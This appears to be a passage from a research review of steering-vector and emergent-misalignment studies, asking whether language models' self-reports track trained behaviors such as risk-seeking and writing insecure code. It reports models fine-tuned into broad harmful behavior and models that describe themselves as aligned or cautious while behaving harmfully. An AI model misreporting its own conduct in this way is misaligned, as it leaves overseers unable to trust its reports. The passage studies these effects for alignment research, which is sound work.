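The transfer test avoids most of these problems because it measures the vectors' effects instead of their similarity. Its main weakness is that the team did not publish the unsteered model's scores. A code score of 0.22 could reflect a large increase, no change or a decrease, depending on how often Qwen calls its code insecure without steering.

One way to express this is to ask how much of the possible change the other domain's vector produces:

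T = (s − s₀)/(s′ − s₀)

Here s is the score with the other domain's vector, s′ is the score with the domain's own vector, and s₀ is the unsteered score. For risk to code, the best s is 0.22, and s′ is 0.85. If s₀ is 0.20, then T = 0.02/0.65, or about 3%, and almost nothing transfers. If s₀ is 0.02, then T = 0.20/0.83, or about 24%, which would be a substantial effect for a vector unrelated to code. If s₀ is 0.30, the risk vector makes the model describe its code as *more* secure.

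The maximum possible positive transfer is smaller for the code vectors. With a risk score of 0.11, T is 11% if the unsteered model never gives a risk-seeking answer, and lower otherwise. If the unsteered score were 0.40, T would be about −48%, meaning that the code vector would strongly reduce risk-seeking.

The asymmetry between the two directions could arise without any transfer, if the two unsteered scores were 0.20 and 0.10. The scores also fit the idea that risk vectors affect reports about code more than code vectors affect reports about risk. One might expect this because a security hole is a kind of risk, while a gamble has no obvious connection to programming.

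A second comparison uses vectors with no relevant meaning, because adding any sufficiently long vector can disturb a model's answers. Lederman and Mahowald found large effects of this kind. They told the model Qwen3-235B that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added a vector for a random concept, and asked whether the model detected anything. At one layer and strength where the model seemed to detect injections well, it also claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers.

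These rates are close to the transfer scores, though the settings are very different. The false claims appeared when the question resembled the prompt about injected thoughts. On plain questions whose answer was obviously no, Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general tendency to say yes, and an internal measurement suggested that the vectors made "yes" less likely. An irrelevant vector can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the question, so Bozoukov and colleagues' question "Is the code you write vulnerable?" needs random vectors of the same length as a control.

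The order of the choices could matter too. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes models that were easier to steer toward answers with certain features, such as a particular position among the options. The risky answer comes first in "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", while the insecure one comes second in "Do you write secure or insecure code?" A vector that made the model more likely to choose the first option would raise the risk score and lower the insecure-code score without affecting any self-description. Asking each question with the options in both orders would fix this.

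Averages also hide variation between questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors obtained from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. If a domain had five questions, a transfer score of 0.20 could mean the vector moved all five answers slightly, or that it reversed one and left the others unchanged. The second result would suggest the vector interacts with the wording of that question, and would be poor evidence of a shared representation.

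The team also did not measure behavior after the transfer, so a low self-report score could mean either that self-report failed to follow a change in behavior or that it correctly reflected code that was still secure. If the risk vector made Qwen write insecure programs without changing how it described its code, that would mean the representation of risk is not specific to choices, and that self-report failed to follow behavior when the change came from an unfamiliar source.

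The cross-domain tests left out the word game, which has much less in common with risk or insecure code than they have with each other. This makes the negative result slightly more convincing, because the two tested domains both involve a kind of recklessness. If a broad trait like that controlled the self-reports, this pair should have been one of the easiest places to see it.

### Whether different vectors mean different mechanisms

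Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors non-identifiable, because vectors that look unrelated can have the same effect on a model's outputs. The nine low cosine similarities therefore don't prove that risk and insecure code use different mechanisms.

The mathematical argument is sound for small changes, but their experiments are less conclusive about how common the problem is. In one test, they added random vectors of length 1 to a steering vector and found negligible differences in the resulting text, with an average effect of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. This would be expected if the steering vector was much longer than 1. In another, the two sentiment vectors for Llama, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, produced texts that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The vectors may have had the same effect, but the texts would also score similarly if neither vector had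 much effect on the classifier.

Their estimate of how many directions matter has a similar problem. They found that activations effectively occupied about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they used 200 prompts, and if they took one activation from each, they could not have found more than 200 dimensions in any model. They also acknowledge that they didn't verify whether later layers ignore the directions in which activations rarely vary.

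Ying and colleagues provide better evidence that plain cosine similarity can mislead. They compared probes trained on different kinds of truth, and asked how well the similarity between two probes predicted whether one would work on the other's data. Plain cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation. A version that gives more weight to the directions in which the data vary explained 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

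Here a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary along each direction. For example, suppose the activations have three entries with variances of 100, 0.01 and 0.01, and the probes are a = (1, 3, 0) and b = (1, 0, 3). Their plain cosine similarity is only 0.1, but their weighted similarity is 100/100.09, or about 0.999. The probes differ only in entries that barely vary, so they would give almost identical results on real data.

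This formula is designed for probes, which only read activations. A comparison of steering vectors should weight each direction by how strongly later layers respond to it. If J is the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into a change in the output, one can compare Jv₁ with Jv₂ instead of v₁ with v₂.

However, non-identifiability cannot explain the transfer results. If the risk and code vectors were versions of the same vector, with the same effect on everything downstream, the risk vector would raise the code score about as much as the code vectors do. The code score reached at most 0.22 with the risk vector, compared with 0.76 to 0.87 with the code vectors. The two kinds of vector are therefore not interchangeable, whatever the unsteered score is. They could still share part of a mechanism, as in the three-dimensional example where perpendicular trait vectors go through a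 common reader.

Ying and colleagues also argue that a model can have a general representation even when a probe fails to generalize, though researchers have often taken such failures as evidence against one. If they are right, this affects the transfer results too. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic and ethics, worked well on one another's domains. On sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, they scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues think the first probes had found a mixture of general and specific directions, so the general direction existed even where those probes failed.

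By analogy, a vector that raises self-reports in several domains might exist even though vectors trained on one domain don't transfer. Training on gambles would not favor that vector, because a more specific one is enough to fit the training data.

However, success on all the training domains doesn't show that a direction is general. If r raises the risk report and c raises the code report, then r + c may well raise both, and training on both domains together could find this sum. A probe trained on many kinds of truth could similarly add up directions that are each specific to one domain. Showing that a direction is general would require testing it on a domain left out of training.

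Ying and colleagues' own steering experiments also support Bozoukov and colleagues' view to some extent. Domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced its performance. A probe can read information in a model that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. If self-report works like this, the most general direction might exist in models without affecting what they say about themselves.

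### A general signal with specific content

Bozoukov and colleagues count an answer only if it names the trained behavior, so their scoring method would also miss one kind of general mechanism. A model might detect in any domain that something about it has changed, but need a domain-specific vector to identify the trained behavior.

Lederman and Mahowald found a pattern like this for injected concepts. Adding a concept's vector at layer 30 of Qwen3-235B made the model report an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent answers, and it never did so in 30 trials without a vector. It named the right concept in at most 13.9% of the answers at any layer. When it named the wrong one, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Having the model write the concept's name earlier in the conversation improved identification more than detection. Lederman and Mahowald argue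 that models have a general way of detecting an anomaly and guess its content by other means.

This evidence is limited because, at many layers, the model was just as likely to report an injection in a different model, so its positive answers there probably reflect the wording of the prompt. An injected concept is also a sudden disturbance, while a habit learned in fine-tuning is not necessarily one. But if the distinction carries over, specific vectors and a general mechanism could both exist, and we would expect vectors to fail to transfer across domains. "Personas" is therefore a stronger conclusion than the data support. The experiments suggest that each domain's vector supplies its own content, but they do not show what the model does with that content.

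### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

A better test would use one model and at least four domains: risk, insecure code, the word game, and a harmless habit such as preferring short answers. Misalignment directions learned from different harmful datasets can converge, so the test would include a harmless habit, which shared harmfulness should not affect. Researchers would train five vectors per domain, all at the same layer and each from a different random seed.

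This gives 20 vectors, with 40 pairs from the same domain and 150 pairs from different domains. For each pair, the researchers would compute the cosine similarity of the vectors and of the changes they cause several layers later. If pairs from the same domain are no more alike than pairs from different domains by either measure, the similarities provide no evidence about domains. If vectors from different domains are perpendicular but cause similar changes in later layers, the model is probably mapping them to a common representation.

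The next step is to add every vector and measure all four domains, including both behavior and self-report. The researchers should choose the strength so that each vector moves self-report about halfway from its unsteered level to its maximum in its own domain, which leaves room to see changes in either direction. They would need several controls:

- the unsteered model, and random vectors of the same length
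- each question with its options in both orders
- the same questions about another person, such as "my friend Alice"
- a general question about whether anything in the model has changed

The test also needs enough answers to detect small differences between scores. At a score of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.04 with 100 independent answers and 0.013 with 1,000, so only the larger sample would reliably distinguish a transfer score of 0.22 from an unsteered score of 0.15.

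Adding vectors still cannot show whether each domain has its own coupling or the trait vectors share a single reporting pathway. To test this, the researchers could adapt the staged removal method of Ying and colleagues. They would take activations just before the model answers a self-report question in three of the domains, and train a probe to predict whether the answer will attribute the trained habit to the model. The answer words would have to vary, or the probe would learn to predict the word "yes". They would then remove the probe's direction from the activations, train another probe, and repeat until no probe worked across all three domains. The removed directions are candidates for a shared pathway.

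The test uses the fourth domain, which played no part in finding these directions. If removing them ends self-reports there but the behavior continues, the model probably has one reporting pathway for all four domains. If the behavior weakens too, a self-model becomes more likely, particularly if this also happens when the fourth domain is the harmless habit. If self-reports in the fourth domain continue, and removing directions specific to one domain affects only that domain, separate couplings are the better explanation.

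After any removal, the model should still be able to answer factual questions and describe Alice. A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because the pathway might not consist of a few directions. After a negative result, the researchers could disable whole attention heads or MLP blocks and repeat the test on the fourth domain.

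## Whether choices and questionnaire answers about risk share a direction

Comparing risk vectors with insecure-code vectors only makes sense if each domain has a characteristic vector, and this may not be true even of risk. One vector might change how much a model gambles without changing how it describes its appetite for risk, and another might do the reverse. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They extracted vectors from the original models by contrasting their activations, whereas Wang and colleagues had obtained their risk vectors by training.

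### Two games and two questionnaires

The team measured behavior with two games that psychologists use to study risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, there are 32 face-down cards, and the model knows how many of them are loss cards. Every other card earns points, but a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. The model has to state in advance how many cards, k, it would turn over. Its score is

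log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16)

so a model that is equally likely to turn over more than half the cards or not scores 0, and one with a 73% chance of doing so scores about 1. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model decides how many times to pump up a balloon that will burst at an unknown point. Each pump earns money, and a burst loses it all. The scoring is the same.

The team also used two questionnaires. DOSPERT lists 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income at the horse races, and the model rates how likely it would be to do each. The BFI-44 has 44 statements about personality, such as "is talkative", and none mentions risk. People who take more risks tend to score higher on openness and extraversion and lower on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, so the team added the first two scores and subtracted the other three.

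Most of the steering vectors come from contrasting risk-seeking texts with cautious ones, and all have length 1. The team added each vector v to a band of middle layers at every token:

h′ = h + ασv

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's activations along v, so α = 1 is a shift of one standard deviation. The effect of a vector is the score at α = 1 minus the score at α = −1. The team measured the same difference for eight random vectors in each model and used the standard deviation of those eight differences as the unit. It counted an effect only if it exceeded about 3.5 units in the intended direction.

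### Vectors that change one outcome but not the other

The nine methods for constructing vectors fall into four families. The table shows each family's median effect, measured in standard deviations of the random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 on the BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
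| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The descriptions and profiles changed what the models said about themselves but not what they chose, passing the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire and in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors from the model's own choices passed the threshold for choices every time and usually had little effect on the questionnaires.

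The average effect of the descriptions and profiles on choices never exceeded 1.3, even when the team strengthened the steering by increasing α to 8 for a subset of the methods. They also put the same texts in the system prompt, which typically had about 11 times the effect of steering at α = 1. They then computed b/(|b| + |s|), where b is the change in choices and s is the change in questionnaire answers, so a value of 0.5 means equal changes. The median was 0.51 for prompts with instructions but only 0.15 for prompts with descriptions or profiles, so strength alone does not explain the difference between the families.

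### How much of each effect is about risk

The instructions affected both outcomes, which seems to make them an exception, but one of them tells the model to "Flip as many cards as possible", and a vector made from it could simply favor large numbers. To check this, the team made a control vector from "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards". It moved the card score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the vector from the instruction to take maximum risks. After the team removed twelve such control directions from the steering vectors, the instruction vectors kept roughly two thirds of their effect on the questionnaires but only 32% of their effect on choices. The remaining effect on choices did not pass the threshold at any strength from α = 0.5 to 8.

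Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on choices, so they do not mainly represent large numbers. But they might represent how favorable the game is, rather than a taste for risk. In one of the two methods, the team ranked 32 versions of the card game by how many cards the model expected to turn over, then subtracted the average activation for the bottom half from the average for the top half. These versions differ in the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses, and a model presumably turns over more cards when the odds are good. If so, adding the vector would make the model turn over more cards but give it no reason to call itself a risk-taker.

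This is a serious problem for the claim that one trait has separate directions for behavior and self-report. The study shows that several plausible ways of finding a risk vector produce vectors that affect only one outcome, but it doesn't show that the vector with the largest effect on choices represents willingness to take risks. It would be better to rank the games by how far the model's choice exceeds what the odds and payoffs predict.

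Vectors that change choices are nearly perpendicular to those that change questionnaire answers. Removing one kind from the other left 92% to 102% of their effects, but this test is as uninformative here as it was for risk and insecure code. The team reports that vectors for the same outcome are more alike than vectors for different outcomes, by 0.41 in average absolute cosine similarity. A permutation test gave p = 0.049 in every model. Seven vectors allow only 21 ways to assign the labels, so p could not have been below 1/21 (about 0.048), and the team treats the size of the difference as the real result.

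The instruction vectors and the own-choice vectors are nearly perpendicular, and removing either kind from the other left 92% of the effect on choices. Removing the directions from the model's activations at every layer was more informative. The instruction vectors then kept 61% of their effect and the own-choice vectors kept 40%, so the two kinds seem to share some later computation. But both kinds change choices, so this result doesn't show whether choices and self-reports share a later computation.

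The team also removed the twelve control directions from the activations while the models answered the questionnaires. This eliminated the effect of steering, whereas removing twelve random directions left 99% of it. But removing the control directions changed the models' answers even without steering, so it may have damaged whatever they use to give ratings of any kind.

### Making choices and self-reports disagree

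If choices and self-reports were tightly linked, it should be hard to push them in opposite directions. The team tried this by combining a vector B that moves choices with a vector S that moves self-reports:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

They then scaled v to length 1. The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the sign s was +1 to move both outcomes in the same direction or −1 to move them in opposite directions. If B and S are perpendicular and β = 0.5, the combined vector has a component of 0.71 along each.

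With s = +1, choices and questionnaire answers moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and the figure for individual models ranged from 69% to 89%. A model can therefore gamble more while describing itself as more cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-report is "at best a weak tamper-prone signal of behavior".

Choices and self-reports may be weakly linked in some models. Some choice vectors also moved self-reports slightly in the same direction, which made it harder to move the two in opposite directions. Each additional unit of this side effect lowered the rate of disagreement between choices and self-reports by 3.8 percentage points. In Ministral, combinations meant to move them in opposite directions produced the intended pattern 29 percentage points less often than combinations meant to move them in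 the same direction. Qwen showed no difference.

The aligned combinations also show that a vector can move both choices and self-reports without any link between the two, because adding two unrelated vectors can produce this effect. This doesn't explain why the trained risk vector in Gemma moves both, because training on choices alone would not have favored a separate component for self-report.

### Whether risk is one trait

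Kocielnik and colleagues made own-choice vectors separately for a card game and a balloon game, then tested each vector on the other game. On average, the vectors kept only 7% of their effect there. One vector from the balloon game moved the balloon score by 1.63 but the card score by 0.03. If a lack of transfer were enough to define a domain, the two games would be separate domains, even though both measure how far someone will pursue a reward at the risk of losing it.

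The team compares this with human psychology, where risk-taking varies across areas of life and a general factor explains only part of it. In the human research they cite, questionnaires about risk agree with one another fairly well, but behavioral tasks correlate only weakly with one another and with the questionnaires. The models look similar in that vectors from descriptions of risk-takers and from personality profiles overlap. When the team removed all the other self-report directions from each of these vectors, the first kept only 7% of its effect and the second 33%.

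But the self-report vectors may share something other than risk. The personality profiles never mention risk, yet they moved DOSPERT scores about as much as BFI-44 scores. The descriptions of risk-takers had a slightly larger effect on the BFI-44 (7.1) than on DOSPERT (5.8), even though DOSPERT is about risk. These vectors may represent a broader character who is outgoing, careless and not very agreeable. Similarly, if the own-choice vectors represent favorable odds in a particular game, their failure to transfer is little evidence about whether the model has a general attitude to risk.

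There is some evidence for wider transfer. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, also derived a vector from a model's choices, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each gamble paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The model chose between two gambles, the winner stayed, and a new random gamble replaced the loser. If the model's preference for a gamble z has weight π(z), the method assumes that it switches to a new gamble z′ with probability

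π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

For example, if one gamble has three times the weight of the other, the model picks it 75% of the time. Under this rule, the gambles that the model keeps eventually occur in proportion to their weights. After 3,000 choices, the team had an estimate of how strongly the model preferred each possible gamble.

They then asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. They used a lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the preferences from the activations, and took its coefficients as the steering vector. For comparison, they made one vector from the highest price the model would pay for each gamble, and another by subtracting activations for words like "safety" from activations for words like "danger".

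Both vectors based on the model's preferences shifted its choices in four new gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a guaranteed $3,000. The vector made from words had little effect on them. This agrees with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that descriptions of risk-taking don't change behavior.

The preference vectors also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating on an exam, and how it wrote about them. When steered toward risk, it called stealing a cable TV connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. But these are opinions about activities, and Zhu and colleagues did not ask the model to describe its own attitude to risk.

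The transfer is also less direct than if one vector had been used for both tasks, because the results for gambles and ratings come from different vectors fitted to the same preferences. The team fitted a separate vector for each layer and chose the layer with the largest effect on each task. When preferences were measured from repeated choices, this was layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings. Even within a layer, the two ways of measuring preferences could give very different vectors, with correlations of −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41.

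It's also unclear whether these vectors represent risk-seeking. The model presumably prefers a likely $100 to a likely $0 whatever its attitude to risk, so the regression may have found a direction for how attractive a gamble is. Steering along that direction could also make a crime sound less serious. The team used multipliers of up to 900 and did not compare the results with those from random vectors. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, random vectors disturbed questionnaire answers 5 to 9 times as much at α = 8 as at α = 1. A replication on the 2-billion-parameter version of the model could not test choices, because that version already took the risky option every time.

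### Personality tests and numeric ratings

Studies of other traits also find that methods that work on self-report can fail on behavior. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) measured extraversion in three ways: a multiple-choice personality inventory, open-ended responses to described situations, and a classifier that infers personality from writing. Models fine-tuned toward or away from extraversion did well on the inventory but worse on the other two tests. Adding a vector to a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on those two.

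The fine-tuning result may partly reflect the training data. The team's source for personality was a collection of statements that express or deny a trait, which are much closer to inventory items than to behavior in a situation. With emotions, the pattern was reversed. After fine-tuning on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, Llama-3.1-8B expressed the intended emotion in 73.5% of its open-ended answers, but chose it only 46.7% of the time when asked to select its current emotion from a list. One vector added to every layer produced an even larger gap, 72.7% against 1.7%. (The open-ended tasks include describing one's feelings, so part of the gap is between two formats of self-report.)

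A suitable vector could change both measures. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues derived a vector from human-labeled emotional comments and added it only to layers 16 and 17, the scores were 74.5% and 98.6%. Whether self-report changes with other outputs therefore depends on the trait, the data used to derive the vector, and where the vector is added.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found vectors that moved both numeric self-ratings and ordinary responses. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To obtain each vector, they told the model to adopt opposite states, such as impulsive and planning, and compared its activations. Then they added the vector while asking the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. Ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9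 to 2.1 points depending on the state.

The same vectors changed the models' replies to ordinary messages. Another model, acting as judge, compared two replies steered in opposite directions and picked the one that better expressed the state. It was right 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. Sounding impulsive in a reply is different from making an impulsive decision, so this is not clear evidence of a coupling. Kocielnik and colleagues made one of their description vectors in a similar way, from responses the model wrote in a risk-seeking persona, and that vector did not make the models turn over more cards.

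The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. In a separate test without steering, Martorell and Bianchi measured each state with a probe and checked which of the four probes best predicted each rating. The matching probe came first in only 9 of 32 cases, and random guessing would give 8. The match was not entirely random, because ratings were still more closely associated with their own probes than when the labels were shuffled. But in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The self-ratings were also related to the model's ratings of the user almost as strongly as to its third-person ratings of the assistant. This is similar to the Alice result, where a model attributed its own trait to someone else.

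Asking for a rating also changes the model's state. The question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous response. The ratings were associated with the probe scores mainly after the question (0.09 to 0.33 on average, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 before it). Steering can't reveal this because the added vector is present while the model answers. A vector can therefore change a rating reliably even if the rating is normally a poor measure of the model's state before the question.

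The steering experiments also need better controls. The team tested random vectors as controls only in the two smallest Llama models, where four of the eight steering effects were larger than the effect of any of the 20 random vectors.

### Choosing vectors to compare across domains

In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, different vectors move card choices, balloon choices and questionnaire answers, so there is no single risk vector to compare with one for insecure code. Each of these vectors would have a different relationship to the code vector. Two risk vectors can differ from each other about as much as a risk vector differs from a code vector. The vectors also vary by layer. In the same experiments, most steering directions had an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their own version two layers away, and eight layers away the similarity was little higher than between random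 vectors.

The trained risk vector still changed both outcomes. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen a coupling that is weak in the original model. But Wang and colleagues also got this result without fine-tuning, using a vector trained while the model's weights were frozen.

A more likely explanation is the kind of choice. The fine-tuning questions range over galaxies, memes and money and share only the presence of a risky option, whereas the card games differ from one another only in a few numbers. This would also explain why the self-descriptions of Cocola's models trained on bare lotteries are noisier. The self-report questions may also matter, since "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is much closer to the trained choices than a personality inventory is.

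One could test this by training a vector on the original risk questions and applying it while the model plays the card game and the balloon game and answers both questionnaires. If the vector changed the results on all four, the model would have a general representation of risk that the contrast methods missed. If it changed only the verbal choices and the answers to the short self-report questions, the link between behavior and self-report would be narrower than the word "risk" suggests.

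Before comparing the domains, we also need to check that, for insecure code, a vector derived from behavior alone changes both the code the model writes and what it says about that code. In the card and balloon games, the own-choice vectors changed questionnaire answers by only about 4% as much as they changed choices, measured in units of the random vectors' effects. If code showed the same pattern, we could use the vectors to learn how the two behaviors are represented, but not whether their links to self-report are specific or general.

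## Directions shared by several traits

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. All three kinds of training seem to push the model's activations in much the same direction, which is the best evidence that one direction can affect behavior in several domains. Training on insecure code also causes emergent misalignment but often doesn't fit this pattern. Whether self-report also depends on this shared direction is less clear.

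### A common direction for misalignment

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each misaligned model by subtracting one average activation from another. Describing this work in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues write that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing one model's direction also reduced misalignment in models trained on other data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in one model, removing the layer-24 direction from the activations at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

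The same paper points out that all these models were low-rank fine-tunes of one released model, so the finding is that different updates to a common starting point agree. This limitation matters little here, because the link between behavior and self-report concerns a single model. A more serious problem is that the direction comes from contrasting a fine-tuned model with its starting point, so removing it partly undoes the fine-tuning. That would make the model behave better even if the direction represented something other than harm that all the training sets had in common. A useful control would be a direction from harmless training in the same format.

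In a 2026 follow-up, Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. If they are right, a model trained on bad medical advice learns something like "be harmful" more readily than "be harmful about medicine". We should then expect harmful habits to share a direction, but this reasoning doesn't apply to harmless habits.

The overlap extends to attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on the medical, financial and sports data, and ranked the heads by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from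 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing the output of random heads from the same layers had less effect. None of the three models was trained on code.

### Why insecure code often falls outside it

Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models trained on a wider range of data. One dataset contained unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these preferences can also cause emergent misalignment. They then rewrote some of the data as code without changing the content. For example, a question about taste in music became a request for a function that returns the model's favorite kind of music.

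| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
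| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Insecure code looks unrelated to medical advice, but so do aesthetic preferences when they are expressed as code, so much of the difference may come from the format. Format could also explain the near-zero similarities that Bozoukov and colleagues found between risk and insecure-code vectors, because the risk data are multiple-choice questions in English and the code data are programs. Rewriting the gambles in the risk data as functions that return A or B, then comparing the vectors again, would test this.

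Li and colleagues also removed the directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%, so the two directions are not interchangeable. The increase is strange because removing a nearly perpendicular direction should leave the medical direction almost intact. The insecure-code direction may overlap with something that helps the model behave well, but without results for random directions it's hard to say whether the effect is specific to insecure code.

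Their own explanation is that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model:

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

Here x is the activation for the prompt and μ is the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts got less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The team chose the best layer for each combination, but the pattern held across many layers.

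They take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives the model a generally evil persona, since models merely instructed to be evil had an average correlation of only −0.08 in a comparison on a broader set of prompts. This average is misleading, because the four models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in at least one model an instructed persona produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

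*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar result from a different design. Misalignment transferred well between subjects when the task stayed the same, but less well when the task changed.

Li and colleagues did not test questions about the model itself, but these are also prompts. If their finding extends to such questions, the answers should depend on how closely the question resembles the training data. "Are you harmful?" is conversational, so it is probably closer to a request for medical advice than to a request for a program. A model trained on insecure code might then describe itself as less harmful than one trained on bad advice would, even if both models misbehave for the same underlying reason.

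### Whether self-descriptions follow the behavior

Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether models' self-reports track misalignment as it rises and falls. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on false trivia or insecure code to make them misaligned, then fine-tuned them again on correct answers or secure code. The table shows averages over three model sizes, on scales from 0 to 1. The behavior score uses the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt, and the self-rating combines six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest.

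| Training data | Stage | Harmful behavior | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Trivia | Misaligned | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Trivia | Realigned | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Code | Misaligned | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Code | Realigned | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Across 15 models, behavior and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79, but much of the correlation comes from the large differences between stages. The realigned trivia models rated themselves almost as favorably as the original models did but still behaved much worse. Among the misaligned code models, GPT-4.1 mini behaved worst (0.56) but gave itself the lowest misalignment rating (0.28). Realigning the smallest code model, GPT-4.1 nano, lowered its self-rating from 0.35 to 0.23, but its harmful behavior rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23. The self-ratings seem to follow the latest training more closely than they follow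 behavior.

The result for code is weaker partly because of the smaller models. The full-size code model rated its misalignment at 0.51, much closer to the full-size trivia model's 0.69.

The trivia result may also have a simpler explanation. The training teaches a model to give wrong answers, and the original GPT-4.1 usually answers "good" when asked "are you good or evil?". A model that has learned to answer incorrectly would therefore say "evil" without detecting anything about its own behavior, and training on correct answers would reverse this. Asking the trivia models neutral questions about themselves, such as whether they are language models, would help test this explanation.

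Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found much larger differences between datasets. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
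|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split. After training on financial, sports or medical advice, it chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time, compared with 1% to 14% after the other three kinds of training.

The insecure-code model's self-description may be less inaccurate than it looks. If every answer has the same independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

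1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This equals 0.65 when p is about 0.10, or when p averages somewhat more than that if it varies between questions. A model that gives harmful answers a tenth of the time could reasonably say it resembles the aligned system more. But the rate of harmful answers can't explain the difference between datasets, because the security and legal models gave harmful answers about as often as the medical model, yet described themselves in the opposite way.

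Asking models to choose between two descriptions also hides small changes in self-report. Weckauff and colleagues asked about each pair ten times and reported the majority answer. A model with a 20% chance of choosing the misaligned description each time would choose it in a majority of the ten answers less than 1% of the time. On the rating scales, the insecure-code, security and legal models scored between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model, but this shift was too small to change their majority answers.

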